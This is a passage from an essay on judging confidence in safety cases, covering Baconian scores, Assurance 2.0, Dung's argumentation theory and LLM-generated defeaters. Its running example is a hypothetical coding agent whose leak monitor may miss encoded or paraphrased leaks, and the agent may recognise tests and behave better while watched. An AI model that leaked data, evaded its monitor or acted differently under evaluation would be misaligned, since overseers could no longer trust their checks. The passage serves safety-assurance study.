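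How far confidence should fall depends on which doubts the reviewer found. When the company defended its count of zero leaks, it had already admitted that the monitor was not very good with encoded text. So the doubt about encoded text is probably correct, and the claim, as worded, is probably false. The doubt about the 95 alerts is much less serious, because someone can settle it in a day by reading the alerts. The score would still have fallen to 2|7 if all four new doubts had been as minor as this one.

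Suppose the company then reads the alerts and finds that every one was about the leak. It runs the monitor at full load and finds that it skips nothing. It also stages leaks spread over several tasks, and the monitor catches most of these leaks. If these results remove three of the reviewer's four doubts, the score rises to 5|7. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look mainly at how many doubts remain. By that measure the company is worse off than before the reviewer arrived, because it now has two doubts outstanding instead of one, even though it has tested its monitor far more thoroughly.

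If the monitor really does miss leaks in encoded text, testing won't remove the doubt about them. Goodenough and colleagues then allow an author either to fix the system or to change the claim. Their example is a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures, whose makers could tell customers not to use it below freezing. The company could likewise improve the monitor, or claim only that it catches leaks in readable text. The narrower claim would be easier to support, but the company's top claim was that no leak would go unnoticed, so something else would have to deal with encoded leaks.

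A doubt can also come back. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) considers evidence that contradicts a claim after the argument has been made. The argument's author can fix the system, restrict the claim, dispute the new evidence, or accept it and "uneliminate" a defeater. If engineers found that the monitor had missed a run of paraphrased leaks in real work, the company would have to restore its first doubt, and 5|7 would become 4|7. A strength of the method is that the diagram shows which conclusions depended on having removed that doubt.

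### NASA's analysis of the score

Graydon, writing at NASA's Langley Research Center, thinks the trouble comes from using "Baconian probability", Cohen's term for a grade, for something that is only a count. Cohen's grades are ordinal, meaning that they rank hypotheses by support but don't measure how far apart they are. Graydon argues that adding Baconian probabilities makes no more sense than adding or averaging places in a race.

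The order is valid only because of how Cohen set up his tests. Suppose the company compares monitors using a series of four tests. The first uses leaks copied word for word, the second adds paraphrases, the third adds encoded text, and the fourth adds leaks spread over several tasks. Each test combines its new kind of leak with all the earlier ones. One monitor passes the first two tests and scores 2|4, while another passes the first three and scores 3|4. The second monitor has better support because it has passed everything the first one passed and one more test. But the scores don't mean it has 50% more support, since coping with encoded text might matter more than everything else in the series. Its 3|4 also can't be compared with a 3|4 from a series that tests something else, such as whether the agent recognises evaluations.

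Cohen had considered counting the tests that a hypothesis passed, but rejected this because some variables are much better than others at exposing a false hypothesis. In his example, whether a bird is mating probably matters more to a claim about its plumage than the temperature does.

The defeaters in a safety case have no such order, and dealing with one doesn't involve dealing with the others. A score of 2|3 might therefore stand for any of three pairs of removed doubts. Graydon compares two reasons for distrusting a test report: the engineers tested the wrong version of the software, or random errors in a computer's memory corrupted the report while someone was writing it. Both count equally in the score, even though testing the wrong version is an ordinary and serious mistake and the memory errors are so unlikely that some readers would find the doubt absurd.

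Authors can also divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts without meaning to mislead anyone. Goodenough and colleagues discovered this themselves. They describe a small program with four blocks of code and two routes through it, and one successful test that follows one of the routes. The test removes one of two doubts if the author lists one for each route, but three of four if the author lists one for each block. In both cases, only the block that the test never reached is left to check.

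People who use the notation disagree about which scores are better. Graydon describes a later proposal, by another team, that puts the numbers of removed and remaining doubts into a formula for a probability distribution. That team takes 8|10 to show higher confidence than 4|5, because the author found and removed more doubts. Someone who follows the advice to look at what remains would prefer 4|5, because it leaves one doubt instead of two.

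Graydon accepts that the count might still be useful if the defeaters in real safety cases were mostly of similar importance. But somebody would have to show this, and he knew of no published study showing that the count helps people or that its benefits outweigh the errors it causes. He recommends renaming the count and warning readers that nobody has validated it.

### What the method's authors can answer

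Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein had given several warnings of their own before Graydon wrote. They said from the beginning that the Baconian score has little or nothing to do with the probability that a claim is true. In their example, each of the four blocks has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that makes the program fail every time it reaches that block. The program has a 99.6 per cent chance of being free from such errors before the test and a 99.9 per cent chance after it. The score goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which they find more informative about why the test should increase confidence.

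It does show what the test contributed, but a score of 0|4 conceals that the program was 99.6 per cent likely to be free of such errors before anyone had tested it. A person deciding whether to run the program would want to know that. The proposed solution is to put the probability into the claim. An author can claim that a system is safe with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and then list reasons for doubting that claim. Sample size can be handled in the same way. If the doubt is that the system might fail in 15,000 tests, and it passes them all, another 15,000 successes don't change the score. To get credit for them, the author has to make a stronger claim.

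They also warned against comparing scores from different arguments, using the program with two routes as their example. So they had already conceded a good part of Graydon's case.

Their answer about importance is weaker. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues wrote that a score should account for each defeater's likelihood or importance, and promised to study this. Graydon reports that by the following year they had decided it was not essential, because a developer would leave out minor doubts, just as nobody adds negligible hazards to a safety case to gain credit for dealing with them. But someone has to judge how important each doubt is to decide which ones to leave out, and the count then discards that judgement for the doubts that remain. In the company's list, encoded text and the misread alerts would both be serious enough to include, but they are far from equally important.

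They went on to claim in 2015 that 2|3 gives a claim more support than 1|3 and less than 3|3. The comparison with 3|3 is right, provided the list of doubts stays the same, because removing all three doubts includes removing any two. The comparison with 1|3 holds only if the two removed doubts include the one removed in the 1|3 case. A company that had dealt only with encoded text might have a better case than one that had dealt with paraphrases and checked the version number.

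This suggests that a team can still use the score to follow its own progress on a fixed list of doubts. If every doubt that was removed last month is still removed and another has been removed since, the claim has more support than it had. That comparison needs no arithmetic and no view about which doubts matter most.

Comparing two different cases is harder. Graydon derives a rule for this from the work of David Schum, who applied Cohen's grades to witnesses in court. A witness may be lying, may have persuaded themselves of something they did not perceive, or may have perceived the event badly. If one witness does at least as well as another on all three counts, judged by the same ordered questions, the first witness's testimony has at least as much support. If one is more honest and the other had a better view, the rule does not rank them. The company could use such a rule to compare two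 monitors, but the rule would often leave them unranked.

Later versions of the method have moved away from counting. Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and ask the author to justify each grade. In one of their examples, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and tests together give moderate confidence that it does not, and a formal proof would raise this to high. A reviewer can dispute these engineering judgements, but they do account for a proof being worth more than another test. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) develops a language in which assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high belief" and specify how belief passes from one claim to the next, taking defeaters into account.

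BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, reports that it used eliminative induction without any numbers for a certification in 2018, after several years of combining GSN with a probabilistic model. The company says eliminative induction let its staff doubt the structure of an argument as well as the evidence, and that this appeared to make the case more honest. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it fits the view that the list of doubts is more valuable than the score.

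### The list has to be complete

The method changes the regress considerably. Anyone can ask "Why should we trust this?" again after every answer, but the company can finish working through a list of seven doubts, and the reviewer can see which ones it has dealt with. If the list contained every doubt that mattered, and the company had properly removed them all, the reviewer would have nothing left to ask.

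So the argument now depends on the list being complete. One step in the keypad diagram goes from the premise that the makers have dealt with every design error they identified to the conclusion that the design won't cause entry errors. That step has the defeater "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". Every eliminative argument needs a defeater of this kind and, unlike the others, nobody can remove it by examining the items already on the list.

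Diemert and colleagues write that listing doubts merely changes the question to "Have all doubts been identified?", and that this question needs a further argument. An author might argue, for example, that experienced people used a systematic method to list the ways a component can fail. Diemert and colleagues expect some doubt to remain even then, and would report it as a risk. The regress could also start again, since a reviewer can ask whether the people who made the list have experience with this sort of component, and whether their method has missed failures before.

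Goodenough and colleagues point out that engineers already face the same problem when they list hazards. No hazard analysis finds everything, and a system may be used in conditions that nobody imagined. The comparison is most reassuring for systems with a long history, where earlier accidents have revealed much of what belongs on the list. The company has no such history for its agent. It can collect the doubts that people have raised about other monitors, but it has little idea how many are missing. Trials are needed to measure how completely people find doubts.

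The method's supporters recommend it partly as a defence against confirmation bias. Diemert and colleagues illustrate the danger of this bias with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Having to write down doubts might have made some of them think again. But people who were sure of the answer could also have written down three easy doubts, removed them all, and scored 3|3.

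## Answering doubts about answers: when a challenge may stop

An author who lists doubts and answers them has to decide when the list is long enough. Goodenough and colleagues made the stopping points visible but gave no rule for choosing them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose one for the method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0*. The people making a safety case keep looking for doubts until they cannot imagine new information that would change their verdict. By then they must have defeated each doubt they found or openly accepted it as a residual doubt.

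*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts the method because it is among the most developed ways of quantifying confidence. The paper also notes that at most two of the 19 practitioners in a recent study named it as a way of gaining confidence, which suggests that it is far from common.

### A criterion from the theory of knowledge

The rule comes from a debate about what knowledge is. Since Plato, philosophers had usually taken knowledge to be justified true belief. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, illustrates the problem with this definition using Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. Edmund Gettier published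 two cases of this kind in 1963, and few philosophers now accept the old definition unchanged.

Many tried to repair it by asking for a better justification. Frank Ramsey had suggested that the belief should come from a reliable process, but Rushby objects that this only moves the problem to defining a reliable process. Others proposed that the justification must be indefeasible, meaning it has no defeaters. Alice's justification fails this test, because if she learned that the clock had stopped, she would no longer have a reason to think it was two o'clock.

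The case of Tom Grabit shows that this criterion is too strict. We see someone who looks just like Tom steal a library book, and conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to us, Tom's mother has said that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. If we believed her, we would have to give up our conclusion. But she has dementia, Tom has no twin, and he did steal the book. Her statement is a defeater, and her dementia defeats it. So the criterion has to allow defeaters that are themselves defeated, and Rushby admits that this "seems to invite an infinite regress".

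The philosophers want to define knowledge, which requires truth, while Rushby wants to say when engineers have a good enough reason to believe that a system is safe. He calls a safety case indefeasible if no new information would make us retract our belief in it or, "more realistically", if we cannot imagine any such information. On the philosophers' version, Alice's justification fails because the clock has stopped, even if nobody suspects it, whereas on Rushby's working version it fails only if someone can think of that possibility. Engineers can apply Rushby's test, but the result depends on what the people applying it can imagine.

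### Four views of a safety case

Indefeasibility is hard to establish, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, look at a case in four ways.

They give most weight to logical soundness. Every step between claims should be deductive, as Rushby had already proposed in 2015, and people have to judge whether the written justification for each step is good enough. Where evidence enters, the author makes one claim about what somebody measured and a separate claim about what the measurement means. For the coding agent, "The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged leaks" is a measurement, and "The monitor catches most of the agent's leaks" is an interpretation. The claims are kept separate because an accurate measurement can be misinterpreted. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force examined aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 bullet holes per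 square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The count included only aircraft that had survived, so it showed where an aircraft could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes, instead of on the fuselage, where the figures seemed to favour it.

Probabilistic assessment is optional. It puts a number on confidence so that people can compare arguments or decide where to put more effort, but the number doesn't determine whether the case should be accepted.

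Dialectical examination is the search for doubts. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone must later investigate it and either dismiss it or refine it into a specific defeater. Authors can keep the doubts they have refuted as a commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

The software for the method treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* prefers this to a box that reviewers tick to approve a step, because a doubt records what is wrong. The drawback is that a step nobody has read carefully looks the same as one that ten people have read and accepted.

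Finally, the case's authors assess residual risk, the harm that could follow if they were wrong to leave a doubt in place. According to the summary in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the case's author must accept any unresolved defeaters to complete the case.

### When doubts attack doubts

The company's answer to a doubt can itself be doubted, and someone then has to work out whether the original claim survives. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave an influential formal account of this in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). He presents his theory as an account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He ignores the content of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which. An argument stands if nothing attacks it or if all its attackers have fallen, and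 it falls if a standing argument attacks it.

Take a chain of three challenges about the coding agent:

- C: The 300 clean tasks show that the agent leaks in fewer than one task in a hundred.
- D1, which attacks C: The agent recognised the tests and behaved better.
- D2, which attacks D1: The agent mentioned being tested in only two transcripts.
- D3, which attacks D2: The agent can recognise a test without writing this down.

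Nothing attacks D3, so it stands and D2 falls. D2 was the only argument against D1, so D1 stands and C falls. If D3 is removed, perhaps because the engineers find that the agent always writes down what it suspects, then D2 stands, D1 falls and C stands.

Dung's definitions give the same result. A set of arguments S defends an argument if each of its attackers is attacked by a member of S. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. A cautious reasoner starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing. Dung calls the final set the grounded extension. With D3 in place, this process gives {D3} and finally {D1, D3}. Without D3, it gives {D2} and finally {C, D2}.

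In a chain like this, C stands if the number of challenges is even and falls if it is odd. A chain of a thousand challenges is therefore no harder to settle than a chain of two, but adding one more challenge at the end would reverse the result for C and for everything else in the chain. The result is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be in C, because an attack in Dung's theory either counts in full or doesn't exist. A far-fetched objection at the end of a long exchange has as much effect as a serious one.

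Suppose instead that D4 attacks D3, D5 attacks D4, and so on without end. Now every argument has an attacker, and the empty set defends none of them because it attacks nothing. The cautious reasoner therefore can't accept any argument, and the grounded extension is empty. C doesn't stand, but it doesn't fall either, because no standing argument attacks it. The same is true of every challenge in the chain.

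Dung also defines a bolder reading, which accepts as many arguments as can be defended together. In the endless chain, this allows two sets of accepted arguments: C with the even-numbered challenges (D2, D4 and so on), or the odd-numbered challenges (D1, D3, D5 and so on). Each set can answer every attack from the other. A smaller example in Dung's paper also allows two conclusions: that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican, or that he was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker. An optimistic company could therefore accept C while a pessimistic critic rejected it, and both positions would be equally defensible under this reading.

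The endless chain of challenges is an exact form of the regress of assurance. It leaves the claim undecided but doesn't show that it is false, which is still bad for the company because the company bears the burden of proof. But the sceptic has to establish that every answer faces a further challenge. Asking "And why should I believe that?" is not enough unless we agree to count the question as an attack. People can use Dung's theory to work out what follows from the challenges they have admitted, but not to decide which challenges to admit.

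### The same chain in Assurance 2.0

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Rushby and their co-author Kate Netkachova consider logics for working out what to believe when premises conflict, but decide against using them. They only want to know which parts of a case are still in dispute, since a finished case should have no active doubts.

Their rules label each claim true, false or unsupported. If a defeater is false, the rules ignore it. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it attacks becomes unsupported. This agrees with Dung on the main point, that no claim stands while a live doubt attacks it. Under both accounts, the company could never close a case that contained an endless chain. The rules work upwards from the ends of the argument, and an endless chain has no end to start from.

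Dung and Assurance 2.0 differ on how to treat a doubt that nobody has investigated. For Dung, D3 is accepted because nothing attacks it. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt with no argument behind it is itself unsupported, but it still makes its target unsupported. Anyone can therefore suspend a claim by raising a doubt, but cannot show the claim to be false that way. This seems sensible for safety, because a bare doubt obliges someone to investigate without prejudging the result.

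They also differ about what happens when D3 is removed. Suppose the company has good evidence for D2, so D2 is true. Under the rules as written, a true defeater makes its target unsupported rather than false, so D1 becomes unsupported, which is still enough to make C unsupported. The text of the same report describes a good argument for a second-level defeater as refuting the first, but the rules produce that result only if D2 is an "exact" defeater, one that asserts precisely that D1 is not so, or if there is evidence that directly contradicts D1.

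| Situation | Dung's cautious reading | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, D2 and D3 are all in place | C falls | C is unsupported |
| Someone removes D3, and D2 has good evidence | C stands | C is unsupported, unless D2 is the exact denial of D1 |
| The chain never ends | C is undecided | The case never closes |
| D1 is the only challenge, and the author accepts it as a residual doubt | C falls, because the theory has no such option | C stands |

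The stricter treatment of D2 is right for the coding agent. Finding only two mentions of a test weakens the suspicion that the agent recognised the tests, but doesn't show that it failed to recognise them. An exact defeater would have to be the claim that the agent did not recognise the tests, and the company would need evidence for that.

The report's example is a newly installed electric light. The top claim of the case is that the light is OK, based on the bulb, the switch and the wiring being OK. Somebody objects that any of the three might work now but fail soon. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED, which has a long life. This refutes the worry about the bulb, but nobody has examined the switch or the wiring, so the objection remains and the top claim is unsupported. The report's remedy is to revise the case so that "OK" also covers the near future.

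Even if the electrician had also refuted the worries about the switch and the wiring, the rules would not make the objection false, because the list of reasons might be incomplete, as in any eliminative argument. The author would have to claim outright that the light will not fail soon and justify that claim.

The last row of the table matters most for the regress. When an author accepts a doubt as residual, the rules label it false, so the software treats a doubt that people have decided to live with the same as one they have shown to be mistaken. An author can therefore end any chain by deciding to accept a doubt, and stopping there is justified only if that decision was a good one.

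### Methods that engineers justify once

A chain can also end at a method that someone has already justified. Bloomfield and Rushby call a reusable argument of this kind a theory. A theory about a testing technique, for example, would explain what the technique can show, under what conditions, and why its tools deserve trust. Ideally, experts examine and approve the theory in advance. The author of a new case then cites it and argues only that the conditions hold. Bloomfield and Rushby would like authors to assemble most of a case from theories, and hope engineering communities will develop enough of them to supplement or even replace today's standards.

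*Assurance 2.0* gives an example from the nuclear industry in which an analyst applies the theory of statistical testing to a report of random tests and concludes that a system is reliable to a certain degree. The analyst then doubts whether the theory applies, and separates the facts in the report from the conclusion drawn from them. This shows that the claim "Passed N tests" is too vague. The theory requires N successes in a row and no failures in any other tests, but a system could pass N tests after failing several others. For the coding agent, 300 clean tasks would be much weaker evidence if the company had discarded an earlier run in which the agent leaked. A reviewer who knew the theory would know to ask about discarded runs.

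The DNV paper also lets a case rely on established methods without arguing for them. Assurance 2.0 requires more, because a theory may have its own safety case, which a doubtful reader can consult. The regress continues inside that case, but specialists must deal with it only once, and everyone who uses the theory has a reason to look for mistakes. But a mistake they all miss will enter every case that cites the theory, making it a common-cause failure.

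Rushby appeals to experience to justify stopping at a theory. Logic can't justify it, because the theory's own case also rests on evidence. He recommends deriving theories for critical systems from guidelines that have already worked, and his main example is DO-178C, the guideline for software in commercial aircraft. He wrote in 2020 that no civil aircraft had ever suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of DO-178C or its predecessor. He maintained this after the Boeing 737 Max crashes because, as far as anyone knew, the software involved had done what its requirements specified. The requirements were wrong, but a different guideline covers those, and Boeing had apparently not followed it with any care.

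That record is impressive, and it is a much better reason to stop than a committee's approval. But it supports only the often-tested claim that software built this way does what its requirements specify. People died because the requirements were wrong, and the record gives no assurance that requirements are right.

The coding agent's safety case depends on the theory that a monitor's recall on staged leaks predicts its recall on real ones. To give this theory a record like that of DO-178C, people would have to compare monitors' results on staged leaks with their results on real leaks, including the leaks that the monitors missed. The company could write the theory down and ask experts to approve it, but until someone makes that comparison, other companies that cite it would only make an untested assumption look like an established method.

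### Doubts that people accept

A chain can also end at a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can withstand the failure of one sensor. Experience suggests this is enough, but two sensors could still fail together. The designers can't remove this doubt, so they accept it and say so.

The rest of the assessment ignores residual doubts, so an author who accepts a doubt has to show that ignoring it is safe. The author considers how likely it is that accepting the doubt was a mistake and what the worst consequences would be. If the combination is above a threshold, the doubt is "significant", and the author must treat it as an ordinary defeater and deal with it. A doubt below the threshold is "minor" if many like it could add up to a serious risk. Suppose an automatic checker can't determine whether some lines of code are faulty, so people have to examine them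 by eye. Ten such judgements might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. The author can leave minor doubts in a finished case only if their combined risk is "manageable". "Negligible" doubts, such as a checker's warnings about programming style, stay below the threshold however many there are.

Hawkins and colleagues also let an author tolerate a gap after experts have judged its likelihood and the damage it could do. Assurance 2.0 adds an explicit check on all the accepted doubts taken together. This is valuable because a case can be unsafe even when there was a good reason to accept each doubt.

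Rushby also distinguishes two kinds of doubt, which helps show which ones an author may accept. All testing is incomplete, so a critic can always say there should have been more. Rushby calls this graduated defeat, and engineers manage it by deciding how much testing the claim needs. A noetic defeater undermines the whole basis of the evidence, as when the engineers tested the wrong version, and Rushby requires authors to eliminate it. In the coding agent's case, "You ran only 300 tasks" is a graduated objection, while "The agent recognised the tests" is noetic, because if it is true, running 3,000 tasks wouldn't help.

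So the company is not entitled to accept the doubt about test recognition merely because it can't resolve it. If the company also blocked the agent from sending anything outside the company's network, a wrong guess would do much less damage, and accepting the doubt might then be reasonable.

Leaving a doubt unresolved is therefore easiest to defend when something else in the system limits the harm, because the decision then depends less on a likelihood that nobody can estimate. That limit also needs evidence, but testing a network block is usually easier than finding out what an agent has recognised.

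### Whose imagination?

The main objection to this approach is that "We cannot imagine any new information that would change our minds" describes the people who say it. An assessor with little imagination will soon be able to say it. If Alice did not know that clocks can stop, she could look at the clock, fail to imagine anything wrong with it, and declare her belief indefeasible.

Rushby gives his shortest reply in the slides *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*. Truth requires omniscience, he says, so indefeasibility is a criterion "for justification, not knowledge". An indefeasible case may turn out to be wrong, because the criterion requires only that people have the best reasons available to them. In the 2020 paper, he mentions Charles Peirce's idea that truth is the opinion towards which endless investigation would lead. No company can investigate endlessly,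 so the most it can hope for is a belief that has survived the investigation it carried out.

The reply answers anyone who expects a safety case to guarantee safety, since no method does that. But a critic can restate the objection without mentioning truth. Alice's justification was poor, and it would have been just as poor if she couldn't have imagined a stopped clock. Rushby agrees that it was poor, and says that critics would fault it, as a safety case, for ignoring the possibility that the clock was wrong. They could do this because they know that clocks stop. The "we" in "we cannot imagine" must therefore include people who know how this sort of system fails. Without them, the criterion doesn't establish even good justification.

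Rushby has another answer that deals with this better. Engineers have systematic ways of searching for hazards, so they don't have to rely on imagination alone. The case can include evidence about the method they used, how carefully they applied it, and how well it has worked before. "Have we thought of everything?" then becomes a claim that other people can examine. He insists that this "is not a trick", and he is right, because a reviewer can do more with a record of a search than with an assurance that nothing came to mind. But it doesn't end the regress, because the record is more evidence, and the reason for trusting the search method is again its past success.

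Some philosophers would call it hubris to claim that a list of assumptions is complete. Rushby discusses their standard example, the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature. The law holds only if nothing rigid encases the bar and nobody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end. Rushby concedes the point "in the abstract", but he prefers an author who says "this claim holds under these assumptions, and this is where we make our stand" to one who allows for unnamed exceptions, because the first author shows reviewers exactly what to attack.

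That is a good practical reason to write the assumptions down, but it is not evidence that the list is complete. *Assurance 2.0* includes a more candid approach. In one example, a safety-case author has found two sources of doubt about a statistical model, isn't sure they are the only ones, and adds a claim labelled "other doubts". The method treats such placeholders as temporary. For a new kind of system, it would often be more accurate to leave the placeholder in the finished case and accept it as a residual doubt, if the author can show that any resulting harm would be limited.

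Another worry is that the criterion invites endless nuisance objections. Rushby argues that as a case nears completion, reviewers will increasingly raise objections that the authors have already answered or can answer in a similar way. If he is right, the authors can judge how complete a case is without relying on any one person's imagination, by bringing in new reviewers and seeing whether they find anything new. The reviewer who spent a week on the monitor's case found four doubts that the company hadn't considered, so by this measure the case was far from finished. This measure is only useful if the reviewers differ enough from the authors and from each other, since people with the same training may all miss the same doubts.

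Rushby adds that the method as a whole depends on considering every possible contingency, so people must be able to know and list the possibilities. He thinks they can do this for commercial aircraft, whose designers make conservative choices to keep them predictable. It is much harder for systems that rely on machine learning, whose internal workings may be opaque, and for self-driving cars on busy roads. He hopes to preserve the method by gathering some of the evidence while the system is running. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise confine their 2024 account mainly to conventional systems and say that confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of the coding agent. If its assessors can't imagine what would change their minds, they may have investigated it thoroughly, or they may not know enough about it to think of the right doubts.

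## How well people and language models find the doubts

Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both depend on a good search for doubts, but neither guarantees one. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, an early proposal for using language models in the search, acknowledges this limitation of eliminative argumentation. A few teams have tried to measure how many of the important doubts engineers find.

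### Searching by hand at CERN

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, gives the most detailed measurement of an unaided search. They studied the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The collider's beams carry enough energy to damage it, so the system must detect a failure and steer the beams into a graphite block within 400 microseconds. A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety company, wrote an eliminative argument for the system from public documents. Their diagram had 506 nodes, including 105 defeaters, and the project took about 92 working days.

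Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and the list of doubts. They agreed with the engineers on all 102 doubts that the engineers had classed as relevant. They also found six relevant doubts that the engineers had missed or misjudged: two that the engineers had dismissed as irrelevant, three claims that should have been doubts, and one new doubt. The engineers had therefore identified 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, a recall of 0.94.

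That figure is probably too high, because the 108 includes only doubts that somebody thought of. The experts also began with the engineers' work in front of them, and people reading a long list tend to think about what is on it. Asking the experts for their own list first would have been a harder test. The system was also mature, and CERN's documents already dealt with most of the doubts, so the engineers were largely rediscovering doubts the designers had thought of years before. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for less mature systems, and the coding agent is far less mature than CERN's system.

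The public documents either omitted or did not fully answer ten of the confirmed doubts. Viger and colleagues treat these ten as the main benefit of the exercise, but do not report that CERN changed the machine because of them.

Each engineer had written the branch on one subsystem, and in their weekly reviews they also found six places where one branch depended on another. All six were beneath a doubt. For example, the graphite block's absorbers can withstand a beam of normal density, but another subsystem has to keep the density normal. Modular safety cases tend to hide this kind of dependence, so the finding counts in favour of writing doubts down.

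### A language model as the doubter

People may struggle to find the flaws in an argument they wrote, so several groups have used language models to look for them. Viger, Murphy and colleagues tried this in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024) on the CERN argument and on a 317-node argument for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The model produced 171 defeaters.

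*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), which later reused the data, describes the procedure. The team gave GPT-4 nine fragments of the two arguments and used three prompting strategies, based on background information, generic doubts, and challenges specific to the context. Each doubt had to state what was wrong, where in the argument it was, and why it mattered. Reviewers marked each part 0 if missing or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable.

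One doubt about the cruise control was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of its radar and machine-learning system, so its failures might be unpredictable. This doubt scored 1 for "what", 2 for "why" and 0 for "where" because it named no particular claim. A doubt about the collider was that the argument relied entirely on one system to detect beam loss. It scored 2 for "what", 2 for "where" and 1 for "why".

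Viger and colleagues report that the developers of the two cases confirmed a quarter of the doubts. The other results below come from Viger (2025), in slides also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*.

| Result | Share of doubts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete in all three parts | About 52% | Three reviewers |
| Beyond repair, for example incoherent | About 5% | Three reviewers |
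| A reasonable doubt or a real error in the argument | 25% | The developers of each case |
| Good enough to add to a safety case | About 32% | Eight practitioners in a separate user study |

About half of the 171 doubts were well formed, but only about 43 persuaded the developers, who had to read and reject the rest. Reading them all may still be worthwhile, since the practitioners found the doubts easy to review, and overlooking one weakness in a collider could be far worse than spending a few days reading. But the developers were judging doubts about arguments they had written, and a developer who is sure that a system is safe may reject a sound objection. If any of the confirmed doubts about the CERN case were new, the engineers' true recall was below 0.94.

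The table doesn't show how many doubts the model missed, but the user study allows a rough estimate. About 23% of the doubts were found only by people, and about 30% only by the model. Suppose that these are shares of one pool and that both found the remaining 47%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic works here. For every 100 doubts in the pool, people found 70 and the model found 77, including 47 of the people's 70, or about two thirds. If the model also found two thirds of all the doubts, the total was about 115, and neither found about 15 of them.

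The estimate assumes that people and the model search independently, which is doubtful. A model trained on what engineers have written will probably overlook some of the same doubts they do, in which case more than 15 were missed. The estimate is rough, but it uses only numbers that any team could collect.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless in this role because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. An engineer who reads a foolish objection loses a few minutes, whereas an invented piece of evidence could make an unsafe system look safe. This is true of any single doubt, but a long list of doubts can create false confidence. If a company reported that a model had raised a hundred doubts and that its staff had answered them all, readers would find this reassuring. They should be reassured only if the model would have raised the serious doubts, so the company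 also needs evidence of the model's recall. Viger recommends using the model to support engineers' own search, not to replace it, which limits the danger as long as the engineers don't search less hard because they expect the model to do it.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do much better, but finding out would require repeating the trial. The wider literature is little help. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), slides with the same title as a NASA report by Graydon and Lehman, covers 14 papers, eight of which describe a study of how well the proposal works. Those studies tested models' knowledge of notation, checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written, or compared models and prompts. Reproducing known doubts shows some competence, but the doubts that matter most to a finished case are the ones nobody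 has written down.

### Grading the doubts

If models can produce doubts by the hundred, someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. Rohlinger and colleagues found that the human reviewers in the earlier trial often disagreed about this. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of doubts to which two reviewers gave the same mark, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer used each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When two reviewers marked the "why" of 75 doubts about the cruise control, they agreed on 42, or 56%. Both gave mostly top marks, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, and kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44, for "where" in the cruise-control case.

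Rohlinger and colleagues propose automatic grading as a more objective alternative. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn each doubt into a list of 768 numbers, and trained simple classifiers to predict the reviewers' marks. Some classifiers also used how closely a doubt matched the part of the argument it attacked. They trained the classifiers almost entirely on doubts the reviewers had agreed on, and tested them on 92 doubts the reviewers had mostly disagreed on.

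The headline result, an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, is much less impressive than it looks. In the test set, whenever the reviewers differed over a "what" or a "why", one had given 1 and the other 2, so a grader that always gave 2 would have agreed with one of them every time. The best overall grader came close to this, giving 2s for 169 of its 184 marks on these parts. The 0.84 is for what Rohlinger and colleagues call a general match with both reviewers. Against one reviewer at a time, the same grader scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

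They also report that automatic grading improved agreement by about 40%, but the baseline was the reviewers' agreement on doubts selected because the reviewers had disagreed. The baseline values were therefore very low, down to −0.50. The grader's kappa with each reviewer on "what" and "why" ranged from −0.09 to 0.34, and half of the eight values were below zero, the kappa it would have got by giving every doubt a 2.

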